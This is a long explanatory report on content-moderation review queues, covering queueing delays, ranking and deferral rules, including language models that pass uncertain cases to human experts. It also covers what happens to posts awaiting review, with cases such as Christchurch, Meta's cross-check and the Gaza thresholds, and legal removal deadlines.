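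In the simulator, a little extra work caused a long delay. In one test, Makhijani and colleagues moved a queue from reviewers in India and the Philippines to a team in Texas with 1,660 hours available. The Texas team's work rose 3 percent, from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, which took it from 96.4 to 99.6 percent busy. The average time to a decision rose sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343 seconds (about 22 minutes). The simple formula would have predicted a slightly larger increase, about eightfold, because spare capacity fell from 59 hours to seven.

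Makhijani and colleagues used simulation because standard results in queueing theory assume steady arrivals and enough reviewers to keep up. They write that neither condition held at Facebook. If a platform flags more posts than its reviewers can handle, some will never get a review, and the ranking determines which ones.

### Ranking and the posts left at the bottom

When a reviewer at Facebook became free, the system chose a segment (a group of queues), then a queue within it that the reviewer could work on, then a job. A formula ordered the jobs within the queue. Makhijani and colleagues describe an ideal in which each job has a "review value", the bad experiences that a review would prevent relative to the effort it takes. A simple version depends on how many views the post will probably get, how severe the suspected violation is and how long the review will take.

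One formula they tested was meant to catch posts that were spreading fast:

priority = predicted views × max(1, w₁p₁, w₂p₂, w₃p₃)

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are classifiers' estimates of how likely the post is to be about civic matters, health or Covid-19, and the weights w₁ to w₃ set how much each topic counts. When the weights were raised, reviewers checked more of the widely seen posts on these topics but fewer of the widely seen posts overall.

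Ranking mostly moves waiting time from some posts to others. It reduces the average wait if quick reviews go first, but if all reviews take about equally long, any time saved for one post is added to the waits of others. Suppose 80 high-ranked and 15 low-ranked posts reach the invented team each hour. If the team reviews posts in order of arrival, each takes 12 minutes on average. If high-ranked posts always go first, they take about three minutes and low-ranked ones take about an hour.

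Now suppose the low-ranked posts increase to 30 an hour. The high-ranked posts still take about three minutes, but reviewers have time for only 20 of the 30 others. The wait for low-ranked posts keeps growing if reviewers take them in order of arrival. If reviewers always take the highest-ranked of them first, roughly the bottom third is never reviewed. The platform's published median would barely show the problem, because 80 of the 100 posts decided each hour took only minutes.

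Makhijani and colleagues warn that the same effect can occur between queues. Strict ranking can easily starve a queue of reviews if its reviewers are also qualified for a more important one. On a market with 51 queues in three segments, A, B and C, they tried giving 60 percent of picks to A and C together and 40 percent to B. Most of the valuable jobs were in A and C, but strict ranking put C last. When reviewers were scarce, strict ranking produced more review value because they spent nearly all their time on A. With more reviewers, the percentage split did better because they reached the valuable jobs in C.

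Another remedy is to raise a job's priority the longer it waits. For reports that need a very quick answer, Makhijani and colleagues proposed

p(t) = p_escalate + α · commit(t)

where p_escalate is the estimated chance that the job will need escalation, commit(t) grows with the time it has already waited, and α sets how much waiting counts. In the simulation, a higher α meant that fewer jobs missed the review deadline, but urgent ones took longer. This guards against starvation only while there is enough capacity overall. If posts keep arriving faster than reviewers can decide on them, ageing spreads the growing delay more evenly without stopping it.

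Posts wait longest under such a system when their predicted audience is small, the suspected violation is mild, the review will take a long time, or few reviewers read the language. There is a good case for putting posts with small predicted audiences last, since an hour's delay exposes fewer people to them. If a post draws more viewers than predicted, the system can move it up, but by then many of the people an earlier review would have protected have already seen it.

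This account describes Facebook in early 2021, and some of it concerns formulas the company simulated, which may not be the ones it used. Sorting by software was still recent then. Makhijani and colleagues cite a November 2020 report in The Verge that Facebook had started using AI to order posts for review. The known change since then is to moderation policy, which Meta announced in January 2025. That change may have affected which posts enter the queues, but it doesn't show how Meta now ranks them.

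### A rule that depends on the length of the queue

Ranking deals with posts already in the queue, but a platform can also send fewer posts to it. A system has to learn when to decide by itself and when to pass the decision to a person, a general problem researchers call learning to defer. According to *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), the systems in the founding work of 2018 and 2020 learned this from a fixed set of labelled examples, and that work did not account for how each handoff lengthens the wait for later ones. Lykouris and Weng (2025) built a model of content moderation that accounts for this delay.

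The model divides time into short periods. When a post arrives, the software can identify its type, which is any combination of measurable features, but not how harmful the post is. A reviewer discovers this, and it is expressed as the post's cost, c. If the post is harmful, c is positive and measures the harm it does in each period it stays up. If the post is harmless, c is negative and measures what users lose in each period it is down. Each type also has a lifetime ℓ, the number of periods for which people still view a post of that type.

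The platform immediately leaves a post up or removes it, depending on whether posts of that type are harmful on average. It also decides whether to send the post to the review queue, and which waiting post a free reviewer should take next. The software's first decision stands until a reviewer reaches the post.

Leaving a post unreviewed causes an expected loss even if the software has exact averages for each type of post. Suppose half of all text posts of some type do 1 unit of harm in each period they stay up, and the other half do 1 unit of good. Per post in each period, the platform loses 0.5 through harm if it leaves them all up, and 0.5 through wrongful removal if it removes them all. Call the smaller of these two losses r. It is 0.5 for these text posts, but only 0.05 for videos that are harmful 95 percent of the time, because removing them is nearly always right. Over a post's lifetime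 of ℓ periods, the expected loss from not reviewing it is r × ℓ.

Sending the post to review avoids that loss only once the review happens. While the post waits, it loses r in every period, and it also takes up reviewers' time that other posts need. Little's law provides a convenient measure of this congestion, because the total time that posts spend waiting equals the queue length added up over all periods. Lykouris and Weng's rule therefore compares the loss from not reviewing a post with the number of posts of the same type already waiting, Q. The platform sends the post to review if

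β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

where β = 1/√(Kℓ_max), K is the number of types and ℓ_max is the longest lifetime. As an invented example, take four types and let the longest-lived posts last 10,000 minutes, about a week. Then β is 0.005, and the rule works out as follows for three of the types.

| Type of post | r | Lifetime ℓ | β × r × ℓ | The platform sends it to review if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to predict, long-lived | 0.5 | 10,000 minutes | 25 | at most 25 of its type are waiting |
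| Easy to predict, long-lived | 0.05 | 10,000 minutes | 2.5 | at most 2 are waiting |
| Hard to predict, short-lived | 0.5 | 100 minutes | 0.25 | none are waiting |

Posts that lose their audience quickly are among the first to go without review as the queue grows. This makes sense, because reviewing a post after everyone has seen it achieves little. But it also means that the software's initial decision will often be final on a fast-moving platform.

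A free reviewer takes the oldest post from the type with the highest score, which is the number of posts waiting multiplied by the speed of review. This puts long queues first, with some preference for posts that reviewers can decide quickly.

### Why fixed thresholds do worse

Lykouris and Weng measure performance by regret, here the average extra loss per period compared with an idealised platform. The idealised platform knows in advance how many posts will arrive and how many reviewers it will have. Its posts lose nothing by waiting, but within each window of at most w periods it can send to review only as many posts as its reviewers can handle. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, the regret of their rule is at most

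w√(Kℓ_max) + K

Regret grows with the square root of the longest lifetime, ℓ_max. The paper also proves that no fixed, non-random policy can avoid this growth in every setting. In at least one setting, any such policy has regret of at least √ℓ_max/6, even when given the average cost of each type.

Fixed thresholds, which are common practice, can do much worse. In a simple case, one post arrives every period, all posts are of the same type, and the reviewer has a 50 percent chance of finishing a post in each period. A threshold that treats all posts of a type alike has to send either every post to review or none. If it sends none, the reviewer sits idle and the regret is at least rℓ/2. If it sends all of them, the queue grows by about one post every two periods until posts reach the reviewer only after their lifetimes have ended, and the regret over a long run is at least rℓ/6. Both bounds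 grow in proportion to the lifetime ℓ, rather than to its square root. For a lifetime of 10,000 periods, ignoring constants, that means a regret of 10,000 instead of 100.

This is a worst case, and real traffic contains many types. A platform with steady arrivals could probably tune its thresholds until they performed well, but they would stop fitting as soon as the traffic changed. In the earlier surge, a fixed threshold would keep sending 150 posts an hour to people who can review 100, while Lykouris and Weng's rule would start to hold back the types for which review matters least. The rule made substantially fewer errors than existing practice in experiments with datasets of online comments, but those experiments were not run on a live platform.

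A rule of this kind can make average decision times look better by sending fewer posts to reviewers, because a post kept out of the queue has no decision time and is left out of the average. Platforms would also need to publish the share of flagged posts that reached a reviewer.

### How the queue affects what software learns

So far this section has assumed that the average harm of each type of post is known. In practice the software has to estimate it from reviewers' decisions, which exist only for posts that somebody reviewed. Researchers call this selective sampling. It makes some errors very persistent, because software that wrongly classifies a type of post as harmless never sends it to review and so never receives the labels that would correct the error. The harmful images on Bluesky that scored just below the threshold are examples of posts that can miss review in this way. User reports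 and appeals supply some labels from outside this process, but only for posts that somebody chose to report or contest.

Lykouris and Weng show that software can fail to learn about an uncertain type of post even when it values reviews of that type more highly than the data so far suggest. In their example, the software starts with data showing that text posts are evenly split between harmful and harmless. It has no data on videos, 95 percent of which are harmful. Videos also have much shorter lifetimes, so the rule lets fewer of them into the queue. Reviewers always take posts from the longer queue, so they almost certainly never reach a video during the run. Without any labels for videos, the software's estimate for them stays at zero, and it leaves them all up.

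Their solution is a small separate queue for learning. It holds one post at a time, from a type whose average could still plausibly be clearly harmful or clearly harmless, and reviewers take that post before any other. With few types whose averages are clearly above or below zero, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is then at most

√ℓ_max + ℓ_max/√T + ℓ_max^1.5/T

where T is the number of periods so far. The first term is the price of congestion, which never goes away, and the other two are the price of learning, which fades with time. With lifetimes of 10,000 periods and a million periods of experience, they come to 100, 10 and 1. If there are too many types to learn separately, a further version estimates harm from shared features and groups posts that take similar time to review. The bound then no longer depends on the number of types, but its leading term rises to w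 × ℓ_max^(2/3), or about 464 times w in this example.

Review delays also slow the software's learning, because labels arrive only when reviews are complete. When a surge brings a new kind of post, the software keeps making the same mistake while those posts wait. If ranking means that reviewers mostly see posts with large predicted audiences, the next classifier will learn mostly from popular posts and may do worse on the rest. Facebook's reviewers also had less time to enforce the rules because they spent hours labelling posts to train software.

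### If reviewers are sometimes wrong

Lykouris and Weng assume that a reviewer always discovers how harmful a post is, which is doubtful in moderation. Two of Meta's reviewers reached opposite verdicts on the same Pakistani video, and researchers who checked Bluesky's "rude" labels agreed with only about half. Single decisions also seem to have been unreliable enough at Facebook for it to build CLARA, a system that, as Makhijani and colleagues describe it, estimates how often reviewers confuse one category with another and combines several decisions into a more accurate one.

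Reviewers' errors affect which posts are worth reviewing. Suppose reviewers are wrong about one post in ten and their decision always overrides the software's. For the evenly split text posts, review still reduces the expected loss per period from 0.5 to 0.1. But for the videos, the expected loss from relying on the software's guess is only 0.05, so review doubles it to 0.1. When the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, sending a post to a person helps only if the person is less likely than the software to be wrong about it.

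For training, the pattern of reviewers' errors matters more than their number. If reviewers mislabel a random tenth of the videos, the average score in the data falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and the software still correctly learns that such videos are usually harmful. But if reviewers consistently misread one dialect or one kind of joke, the software will learn the same mistake, and more labels from them won't correct it.

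A second opinion reduces errors but adds to the queue. In the example of 90 posts an hour, sending one post in ten to a second reviewer raises the workload to 99 reviews an hour, and the average time for a review rises from six minutes to an hour. Platforms short of reviewers therefore have a reason to accept single decisions even when they know some are wrong.

### Deferral by language models

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same reasoning to large language models that answer routine cases and pass uncertain ones to people. The model of Saketos and colleagues, from October 2026, is the closest to Lykouris and Weng's. A language model attaches a confidence level to each answer, for example by answering the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. The system then accepts the answer or sends the question to a queue of experts. With full knowledge of the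 model's accuracy at each level, the best policy is to defer whenever that accuracy is below

1 − M/c_e

where c_e is the cost of a wrong answer and M is the full cost of one more handoff, including the extra delay it causes later. If a wrong answer costs 10 and a handoff costs 2, the system should defer answers that are less than 80 percent likely to be right. If a backlog raises the cost of a handoff to 5, it should defer only those below 50 percent. The threshold therefore falls as the queue grows.

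The system has to learn the accuracies as it runs, and again it gets labels only for the answers it defers, after the experts have dealt with them. Saketos and colleagues assume the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence so far, which sends more questions to experts early on and prevents a few lucky answers from ending the checks too soon. With K confidence levels and T rounds, the total regret grows at most in proportion to √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average per round falls towards zero. If every accuracy is at least a distance γ from the threshold, the growth is slower still, in proportion to K log T/γ. Lykouris and Weng's regret never falls to zero, but that doesn't make their method worse, because they compare it with a platform on which waiting carries no penalty, whereas Saketos and colleagues use the best policy that faces the same queue.

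Saketos and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems and medical exam questions, using Qwen models. On 50,000 medical questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when the experts cleared each question before the next round, but it was essential for low regret when they worked more slowly. Nobody knows yet whether this carries over to moderation. The experts in the model are always right, which is a more plausible assumption for exam questions than for suspected threats. Every waiting question also carries the same penalty per round, whereas the harm from delay in moderation depends on the post's audience.

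In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied content moderation, but their study did not include a queue. Most of them work for Zefr, a vendor with a commercial interest in the field. Their method asks a language model whether a post breaks a rule, and the model answers with one of four digits, which stand for no, yes, not enough evidence, and a rule that doesn't settle the case. A second, simpler model then estimates how likely the answer is to be right, using the probability the language model assigned to each digit, its stated confidence and whether it chose one of the two inconclusive answers. If the estimate is below a fixed threshold, a person reviews the post. Cases that lack evidence go to senior reviewers, while gaps in the rules can prompt a change of policy, so that reviewers don't have to interpret the same unclear rule for each post. On two moderation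 datasets, Bachar and colleagues report that their method balanced accuracy and cost better than existing measures of uncertainty.

Their threshold depends on the relative cost of a review and an error. They set the cost of a review at about 64 percent of the cost of an undetected error, which they estimate from the revenue lost when customers leave. On those figures, a review should be worthwhile only if the language model is more than 64 percent likely to be wrong. But their formula includes both a cost for each error that gets through and a saving for each one that a reviewer catches. This counts the benefit of a review twice and halves the break-even point to 32 percent. The formula keeps the cost of a review constant, so the threshold would stay the same during a surge, when each handoff delays the most other posts. The calculation may also largely leave out harm to people who are not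 customers.

Disagreement between a system's decisions is a simpler signal for deferral. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) examines whether changing the form of a code-mixed message, which combines two or more languages, changes a moderation system's decision. When the decisions disagree, the system defers to a person. The study uses this rule as a deliberately simple baseline. It doesn't need a well-calibrated confidence score, but the posts it sends to review need people who can read each language in the mix. If a platform has only a few such reviewers, these posts will wait longer than others, even when those reviewers are no busier than the rest of the staff.

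## What happens to a post while it waits for a decision

While a post waits for a decision, the platform can leave it visible, hide it or show it to fewer people. None of these default states is neutral, because a harmful post does harm for as long as people can see it, and hiding a harmless one silences its author and keeps it from people who wanted to see it.

### A rule for choosing the default

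Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rules. Let h be the harm per hour if it does break them and stays visible, and c the cost per hour of hiding it if it doesn't. If the wait lasts W hours, the expected losses are

visible: p × h × W

hidden: (1 − p) × c × W

Hiding is better when the first loss is larger than the second, which works out as

p > c/(c + h)

Suppose leaving up a post that breaks the rules does 9 units of harm per hour (h) and hiding a harmless post does 1 (c). The platform should then hide any post with more than a 10 percent chance of breaking the rules. A post with a 20 percent chance does an expected 1.8 units of harm per hour if visible and 0.8 if hidden, so the platform should hide it even though it is probably harmless. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent and the post should stay up.

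Only about one in six of the images that Gillespie's nudity detector flags actually contains nudity. If h is 9 and c is 1, the platform should still hide all the flagged images until someone has reviewed them, but if h and c are equal, it should leave them all up.

W multiplies both losses, so it cancels out when they are compared, and a platform can choose a default without knowing how long its queue is. A longer wait still makes the loss larger under either default. For the post that is 20 percent likely to break the rules, the loss over a ten-hour wait is 8 if the post is hidden and 18 if it stays visible. Over a hundred hours, those losses grow to 80 and 180. The size of the audience also cancels out if a larger audience increases h and c in the same proportion.

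The length of the wait affects the choice if harm and news value fade at different speeds. The table gives the threshold for a hypothetical post in three situations, assuming the platform keeps the post in one state for the whole wait.

| Situation | Threshold for a two-hour wait | Threshold for a five-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is 9 an hour and the cost of hiding is 1 an hour throughout | 0.10 | 0.10 |
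| Harm is 9 an hour for two hours, then zero; hiding costs 1 an hour throughout | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Hiding costs 9 an hour for two hours, then nothing; harm is 1 an hour throughout | 0.90 | 0.13 |

When a post does most of its harm soon after it goes up, a five-day hold mostly hides it after the danger has passed. The platform would do better to hide it for two hours and then release it. But this works only if the harm depends on the time since posting. A false rumour about an evacuation route is harmless once the evacuation is over, but a humiliating photograph does its damage whenever people first see it, so hiding it for two hours only postpones the harm.

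News creates the opposite problem. If a platform can review a news post within two hours, it should leave the post up unless it is nearly sure that the post breaks the rules. If review will take five days, it should hide the post even if a violation is much less likely, because nearly all the post's news value comes in the first two hours, while any harm continues. Again, the platform can do better by leaving the post up at first and hiding it later in the wait.

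### Four defaults and their costs

Platforms usually publish posts first and review them later. YouTube says that it acts on videos flagged by users only after a trained reviewer has checked them, partly to protect educational, documentary, scientific and artistic material. It says that when its own software flags a video, the software acts alone only if it is highly confident, and otherwise a reviewer decides. The best argument for publishing first is that a random post is almost certainly harmless, so the probability of harm, p, is far below any sensible threshold until something raises suspicion. Visible posts also attract reports, which help the platform decide what to review. The drawback is that people may see a harmful post, or be its target, before anyone reviews it.

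Holding posts before publication makes most sense when removal can't undo the harm, for instance because viewers copy an intimate picture within minutes. But every harmless post has to wait too. If one post in 10,000 breaks the rules, holding everything is worthwhile only if an hour of harm is more than 9,999 times as bad as an hour's delay to a harmless post. Meta has a lighter alternative that needs no reviewer. When its software detects a possible violation in something a user is about to publish, it warns the user, who can then edit the post. According to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, more than 100 million pieces of content triggered this warning in 12 weeks of 2023, 17 million of them under the policy on bullying and harassment. These figures don't measure how often users heeded the warning.

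Removing a post and letting its author appeal suits material that very probably breaks the rules. It also saves work because reviewers see only the removals that authors appeal. But authors of harmless posts have to notice the removal, appeal and wait for a decision. If they never appeal, the post may stay down for good, and other users can hardly object to the removal of a post they can't see.

In the simple model, reducing a post's distribution never beats the better of the two extremes, leaving it fully visible or hiding it completely. Halving the audience halves the harm if the post is harmful, but loses half its value if it isn't. For the post that is 20 percent likely to break the rules, the expected loss is 1.3 an hour, midway between 1.8 and 0.8 for the two extremes. The case for downranking therefore depends on which viewers the post loses. If the author's followers still see it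 and the platform only stops recommending it to strangers, the author keeps much of the conversation while the post becomes much less able to spread. However, authors may never find out that their posts were demoted. The Board's paper criticises Meta for demoting posts without explanation.

A warning screen can do better than either leaving a post up or hiding it, because it may block a larger share of the harm than of the value. If a screen blocks 80 percent of the harm and 10 percent of the value, the expected loss on the same post is 0.44 an hour, about half the loss from hiding it. This could work for gruesome footage, where much of the harm comes from seeing it unprepared. It wouldn't help against a threat or a post that reveals somebody's home address.

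### The Christchurch livestream

The gunman in Christchurch broadcast on Facebook for 17 minutes on 15 March 2019. Facebook's deputy general counsel, Chris Sonderby, wrote in *Update on New Zealand* (2019) that the video had fewer than 200 views during the broadcast and that the first user report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. The recording had about 4,000 views by the time Facebook removed it.

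According to Good Morning America, New Zealand Police received their first emergency call at 1:41 p.m. and contacted Facebook at 2:29 p.m. Facebook says it removed the video within minutes of hearing from them. The video shows the gunman walking into a mosque and opening fire, so the broadcast presumably began before the first emergency call. If so, the first user report arrived by about 2:10 p.m., and the recording stayed up for at least another 19 minutes.

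Facebook handled user reports of the New Zealand attack video through a slower process because the video was no longer live and users had reported it for reasons other than suicide. Guy Rosen explained in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that Facebook gave priority to reports about live videos, since a quick response might bring help to the scene. In 2018 it had extended this priority to recently live videos, but only if users reported them for suicide. Facebook's software hadn't flagged the video either, which Rosen attributed to a shortage of similar footage to train on and the difficulty of telling a real shooting from a video game.

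Hiding the recording at the first report would have prevented some of the 4,000 views. It might not have stopped the copying, because a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy before anyone alerted Facebook. The harm was heavily concentrated in the early minutes, since one viewer with a screen recorder was enough to start the spread. Facebook then had to deal with 1.5 million attempted uploads over the next 24 hours.

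Some people proposed a delay on all livestreams, like the one television stations use. Rosen rejected it because there were millions of broadcasts a day and a delay would also slow reports, reviews and calls to first responders. Mark Zuckerberg conceded that a delay "might" have limited the views, but said it would "fundamentally break" livestreaming because viewers comment in real time (Fiegerman, 2019, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Facebook Won't Delay Livestreams After New Zealand Massacre*).

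These are good objections to delaying everything. A delay helps only if a person or software checks the video before it appears, and in this case neither software nor viewers flagged the 17 minutes of live footage. These objections don't apply to hiding a recording after the broadcast has ended and a user has reported it. But with that default, one malicious report could take down any recent broadcast. A platform could reduce this risk by hiding only recordings reported for violence and reviewing them before other reports.

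Facebook left the default as it was but said it would re-examine which reports get accelerated review. Two months later, Rosen (2019) announced in *Protecting Facebook Live From Abuse and Investing in Manipulated Media Research* that anyone who broke the most serious rules even once would lose access to Facebook Live for a set period, such as 30 days. Facebook also put $7.5 million into research at three universities, partly to detect altered copies like those its matching software had missed.

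YouTube changed its default, at least temporarily, after the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand. Its software normally flagged suspicious videos for people to review, but at times during the first few hours users were uploading about one copy of the shooting video a second. Neal Mohan, the chief product officer, said in KETR's *YouTube's Chief Product Officer On How The Company Responded To Mosque Shootings* (2019) that YouTube decided a few hours in to remove every video its algorithms flagged. He accepted that legitimate news reports would be removed too, and said the outlets could appeal. YouTube also switched off searches for recent uploads. Both measures were still in force three days after the attack, according to Engadget's *A New Zealand shooting video hit YouTube every second this weekend* (2019).

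Under the rule, an overloaded queue isn't in itself a reason to switch from leaving posts visible to hiding them, because longer waits multiply both the harm from showing bad posts and the loss from hiding acceptable ones. The better justification for hiding flagged videos is that each was much more likely than usual to be a copy of the attack video, and each copy could do grave harm. But hiding them also removed news outlets' reports in the hours when people most wanted them.

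Facebook banned all of the footage, including short segments in news reports, so its software did not have to assess context. Removing a news clip no longer counted as a mistake, although viewers still lost access to it.

### Cross-check and the posts that stay up

Meta's cross-check programme, which kept the Pakistani speech online, by default leaves posts from listed accounts visible while they wait for further review, even after a first check has found a violation. In late 2021 Meta added a second track that selects posts for extra review based on their content instead of their author.

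Meta's cross-check program is meant to avoid wrongful removals. Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day when the Oversight Board began its study, and the Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022, points out that even 99 percent accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day. In comments to the Board, the R Street Institute considered such a system valuable and arguably necessary to supplement automated review, provided it became far more transparent.

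Meta told the Board that a decision on a cross-checked post could take more than five days on average. A copy of a Verge article in The Verge Today (2022) reports the Board's findings that Meta aimed to remove violating posts within 12 hours to five days, but decisions in the United States took about 12 days on average, and one took 222 days. Facebook posts draw most of their engagement in little more than a day, so a cross-checked post that waited five days had probably already reached nearly everyone it was going to reach.

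Since these posts had already failed one check, p was presumably high. Leaving them visible is right only if c/h is greater than p/(1 − p). If four in five break the rules, wrongly hiding a post has to do more than four times as much harm per hour as leaving a violating one up. A large following doesn't justify leaving posts visible, because it raises both c and h. A news organisation might have a better claim, if software often mistakes its reporting for the thing it reports on (a lower p) or if the public badly needs its posts (a higher c). The Pakistani outlet's video fits both descriptions, and in that case the default turned out to be right.

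But the lists also included "business partners", which covered entertainers and, as the Board understood it, major companies and celebrities. Meta told the Board that it generally considered preventing wrongful removals more important than limiting views of violating posts, because of "the perception of censorship". Part of the harm from that perception falls on Meta, and the result of the formula depends on whether c includes it. The Board thought business concerns had shaped the programme more than human rights had. Meta also didn't show the Board that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. Without such figures, nobody can tell how high p was or whether the extra days led to better decisions.

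The footballer Neymar's case shows how harmful the default can be. He posted nude pictures of a woman who had accused him of rape, and a backlog in cross-check delayed the decision on them, according to another Verge article copied in The Verge Today (2022). The Board recommended that Meta remove or hide posts with high-severity violations while the extra review continues, and provide enough reviewers for the posts it selects. The first recommendation would make the default depend on h as well as on who is posting.

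On a page last updated in October 2024, Meta said its improved systems made decisions faster and backlogs less likely. It promised to separate accounts listed for human-rights reasons from those listed for business reasons where possible, and to use reviewers who know the language and region. It refused to let users apply for protection or to publish its detailed criteria. If the default treatment of waiting posts is bad, faster decisions reduce the harm but don't fix the default.

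### Lowered thresholds in Israel and Gaza

Meta moved in the opposite direction after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. UPI (2023) reported that it removed or marked as disturbing more than 795,000 pieces of content in three days. Meta lowered the classifier scores at which software removed posts from Israel and Gaza, in every language, under its rules on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. It also became quicker to stop amplifying posts that might break the rules or came close to breaking them, according to Reuters' *Meta says it’s stepping up misinformation enforcement during Israel-Hamas war* (2023).

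A lower threshold makes sense if h has risen proportionally more than c. In a war both rise, because violent propaganda becomes more dangerous and eyewitness footage more valuable. If they rise in the same proportion, the threshold should stay the same.

The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision of December 2023 concerns a video that a user posted on Instagram in the second week of November. The video shows dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza City, and its caption condemns the attack. Meta's software removed the post as graphic violence. The user appealed, and software rejected the appeal because the classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules. No person reviewed either decision. After the Board selected the case, Meta said that it couldn't be sure the video showed internal organs, which the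 rule prohibited, and that even if it did, the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen because its purpose was to raise awareness.

The Board argued that conditions had changed since October. In Gaza, terrorists weren't using social media to broadcast their atrocities, while journalists had limited access to the territory and internet connections kept failing. In terms of the rule, h had fallen and c had risen, yet on 11 December Meta still hadn't restored its old thresholds. That is a strong argument against leaving emergency settings in place without review. But this removal is weaker evidence against those settings, because a post that scored high enough for its appeal to be rejected automatically might also have been removed under the old threshold. The Board says only that the lower threshold "may have" made matters worse.

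A warning screen would have served this post best, but according to the Board, Meta's systems didn't appear able to add one to graphic video whose context condemned the violence. The Board also found it unclear whether the systems could send such a video to a human reviewer.

In a second case the Board decided at the same time, the lowered thresholds did not cause the removal. The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* concerns a Facebook video of a woman begging her kidnappers for her life. A user posted it about a week after the attack to show people what had happened. Meta prohibited footage of the moment of a designated terrorist attack on visible victims, whatever the reason for sharing it, and had put a copy of this video in a matching bank. The Board found that the removal followed the rule and that the rule was justified in the first days, because Hamas might have used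 such footage to degrade hostages and threaten others.

Then the reasons for sharing changed. Families began using the videos to campaign for the hostages' release, and the woman's own family was among them. Meta made an exception in stages:

- Around 20 October, it began to allow such videos behind a warning screen, but only from accounts on the cross-check list.
- On 16 November, it extended the exception to everyone, but only for new posts.
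- On 5 December, it told the public.

Meta said it first applied the exception only to selected users because it was unsure whether it had enough reviewers to apply it to everyone. Software could match the footage, but a person had to judge whether a post condemned the kidnapping or celebrated it. Ordinary users therefore remained under a blanket ban for almost four more weeks. The Board accepted that a gradual introduction could be reasonable but found this one too slow. It also objected that a programme meant to prevent mistakes had given selected users more permissive rules.

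Meta restored both posts behind warning screens. In the Al-Shifa case, it also added a copy to a matching bank so that identical videos would stay up behind the same screen. The Board approved of the screens but considered excluding the posts from recommendations a disproportionate restriction on material of such public interest. Meta replied in *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023) that the post was already back, that the Board had made no formal recommendations, and that the company would take no further action.

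Meta did reduce the harm from mistaken removals in one way. It normally adds a strike to an account when it removes a post, and strikes can lead to suspension. During the conflict, it withheld strikes for automatic removals based on its matching banks, so a wrongly removed post was still gone, but the removal didn't also put the author's account at risk.

### Appeals that come too late

A removed post goes back into a queue only if its author appeals, and it usually stays hidden during the wait. In February 2024 alone, Meta received more than seven million appeals against removals under its hate speech rules. Eight in ten of these users explained the context of their post through a new option that the Oversight Board had recommended. A third of them said the post was a joke, and a fifth said it was meant to raise awareness. These are the users' own descriptions, but they give a reviewer information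 that the original classifier may have missed.

A quick answer to an appeal is of little use if it relies on the same information as the first decision. In the Al-Shifa case, classifiers removed the video and also supplied the grounds for rejecting the appeal, so the user did not get a second opinion. YouTube says that a person reviews every appeal. Ars Technica's *YouTube denies AI was involved with odd removals of tech tutorials* reports that some makers of technology tutorials doubted this because refusals arrived faster than they thought anyone could have reviewed their videos. YouTube restored the videos and denied that automation had caused the problem.

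A successful appeal restores a post but can't make up for the time it was down. The Al-Shifa video was back by 29 November, possibly up to three weeks after the user posted it. An Instagram post typically gets half of its response within about 20 hours. The Board treated both cases as urgent and ruled in 12 days instead of the usual 90, PBS reported. Even 12 days is far too long for a post about yesterday's news, so the useful remedy is to prevent wrongful removals. After the Board overturned the removal of a breast cancer awareness post, Meta changed Instagram's software to recognise more of the relevant context. Over 30 days in early 2023, this change sent 2,500 posts to human review that the software would previously have removed.

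Late appeals also depend on the platform keeping the content it removed. Meta told the Board that it retained violating content for one year. The Board wanted Meta to keep possible evidence of war crimes and other atrocities for longer, because investigators may need a video long after it is no longer news.

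## Legal deadlines and the time they leave for human review

A legal deadline limits how long a platform can take to deal with a post after someone reports it or an authority orders its removal. Shorter deadlines leave time for people to review fewer of these posts, so software or a default rule has to settle the rest.

Suppose a terrorist attack brings a platform 5,000 reports at once, and its reviewers can decide on 100 an hour around the clock.

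| Limit | Reports that reviewers can decide in time | Reports left over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100 | 4,900 |
| 3 hours | 300 | 4,700 |
| 24 hours | 2,400 | 2,600 |
| 48 hours | 4,800 | 200 |
| 7 days | 5,000 | none |

In a quiet period the same team could meet nearly all of these limits, but small platforms may struggle even then. If a forum's only moderator leaves at 6 p.m. on Friday and returns at 9 a.m. on Monday, a report can wait 63 hours. The forum would then miss a 48-hour limit unless someone is on call or software acts alone.

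### What the laws require

Germany's *Act to Improve Enforcement of the Law in Social Networks* (Bundestag, 2017), usually called NetzDG, set the best-known fixed deadlines. Networks with at least two million registered users in the country had 24 hours to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts and generally seven days to remove other unlawful ones. They could take longer than seven days if a post's lawfulness depended on facts, such as whether an allegation was false, or if they referred the case to a recognised independent body. The 24-hour limit therefore applied only to posts that a reviewer should have been able to quickly recognise as unlawful.

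The DSA has since replaced these limits with looser standards. Truong and colleagues point out that platforms must now handle notices in a "timely" manner and remove illegal content "expeditiously", with no set number of hours.

| Law | Content covered | What starts the clock | Limit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetzDG (Germany, until 2024) | Posts that break listed criminal laws, including those on incitement to hatred, defamation and threats | A complaint | 24 hours if manifestly unlawful, otherwise generally 7 days | Up to €5 million, or €50 million for a company, for failures of procedure |
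| DSA (EU, in force) | All illegal content | A notice, or other knowledge that the content is illegal | "Timely" and "expeditious" | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Terrorist content regulation (EU, in force) | Incitement, recruitment, instructions and threats connected with terrorism | An authority's removal order | 1 hour | Set by each country, up to 4% of worldwide turnover for systematic failure |
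| Take It Down Act (US, in force) | Intimate images published without consent, real or faked | A valid request from the person shown or a representative | 48 hours | Up to $53,088 per violation |
| IT Rules, orders (India, in force) | Content unlawful on grounds such as public order, decency or defamation | A court order or a notice from an authorised official | 3 hours | Loss of legal protection for users' posts |
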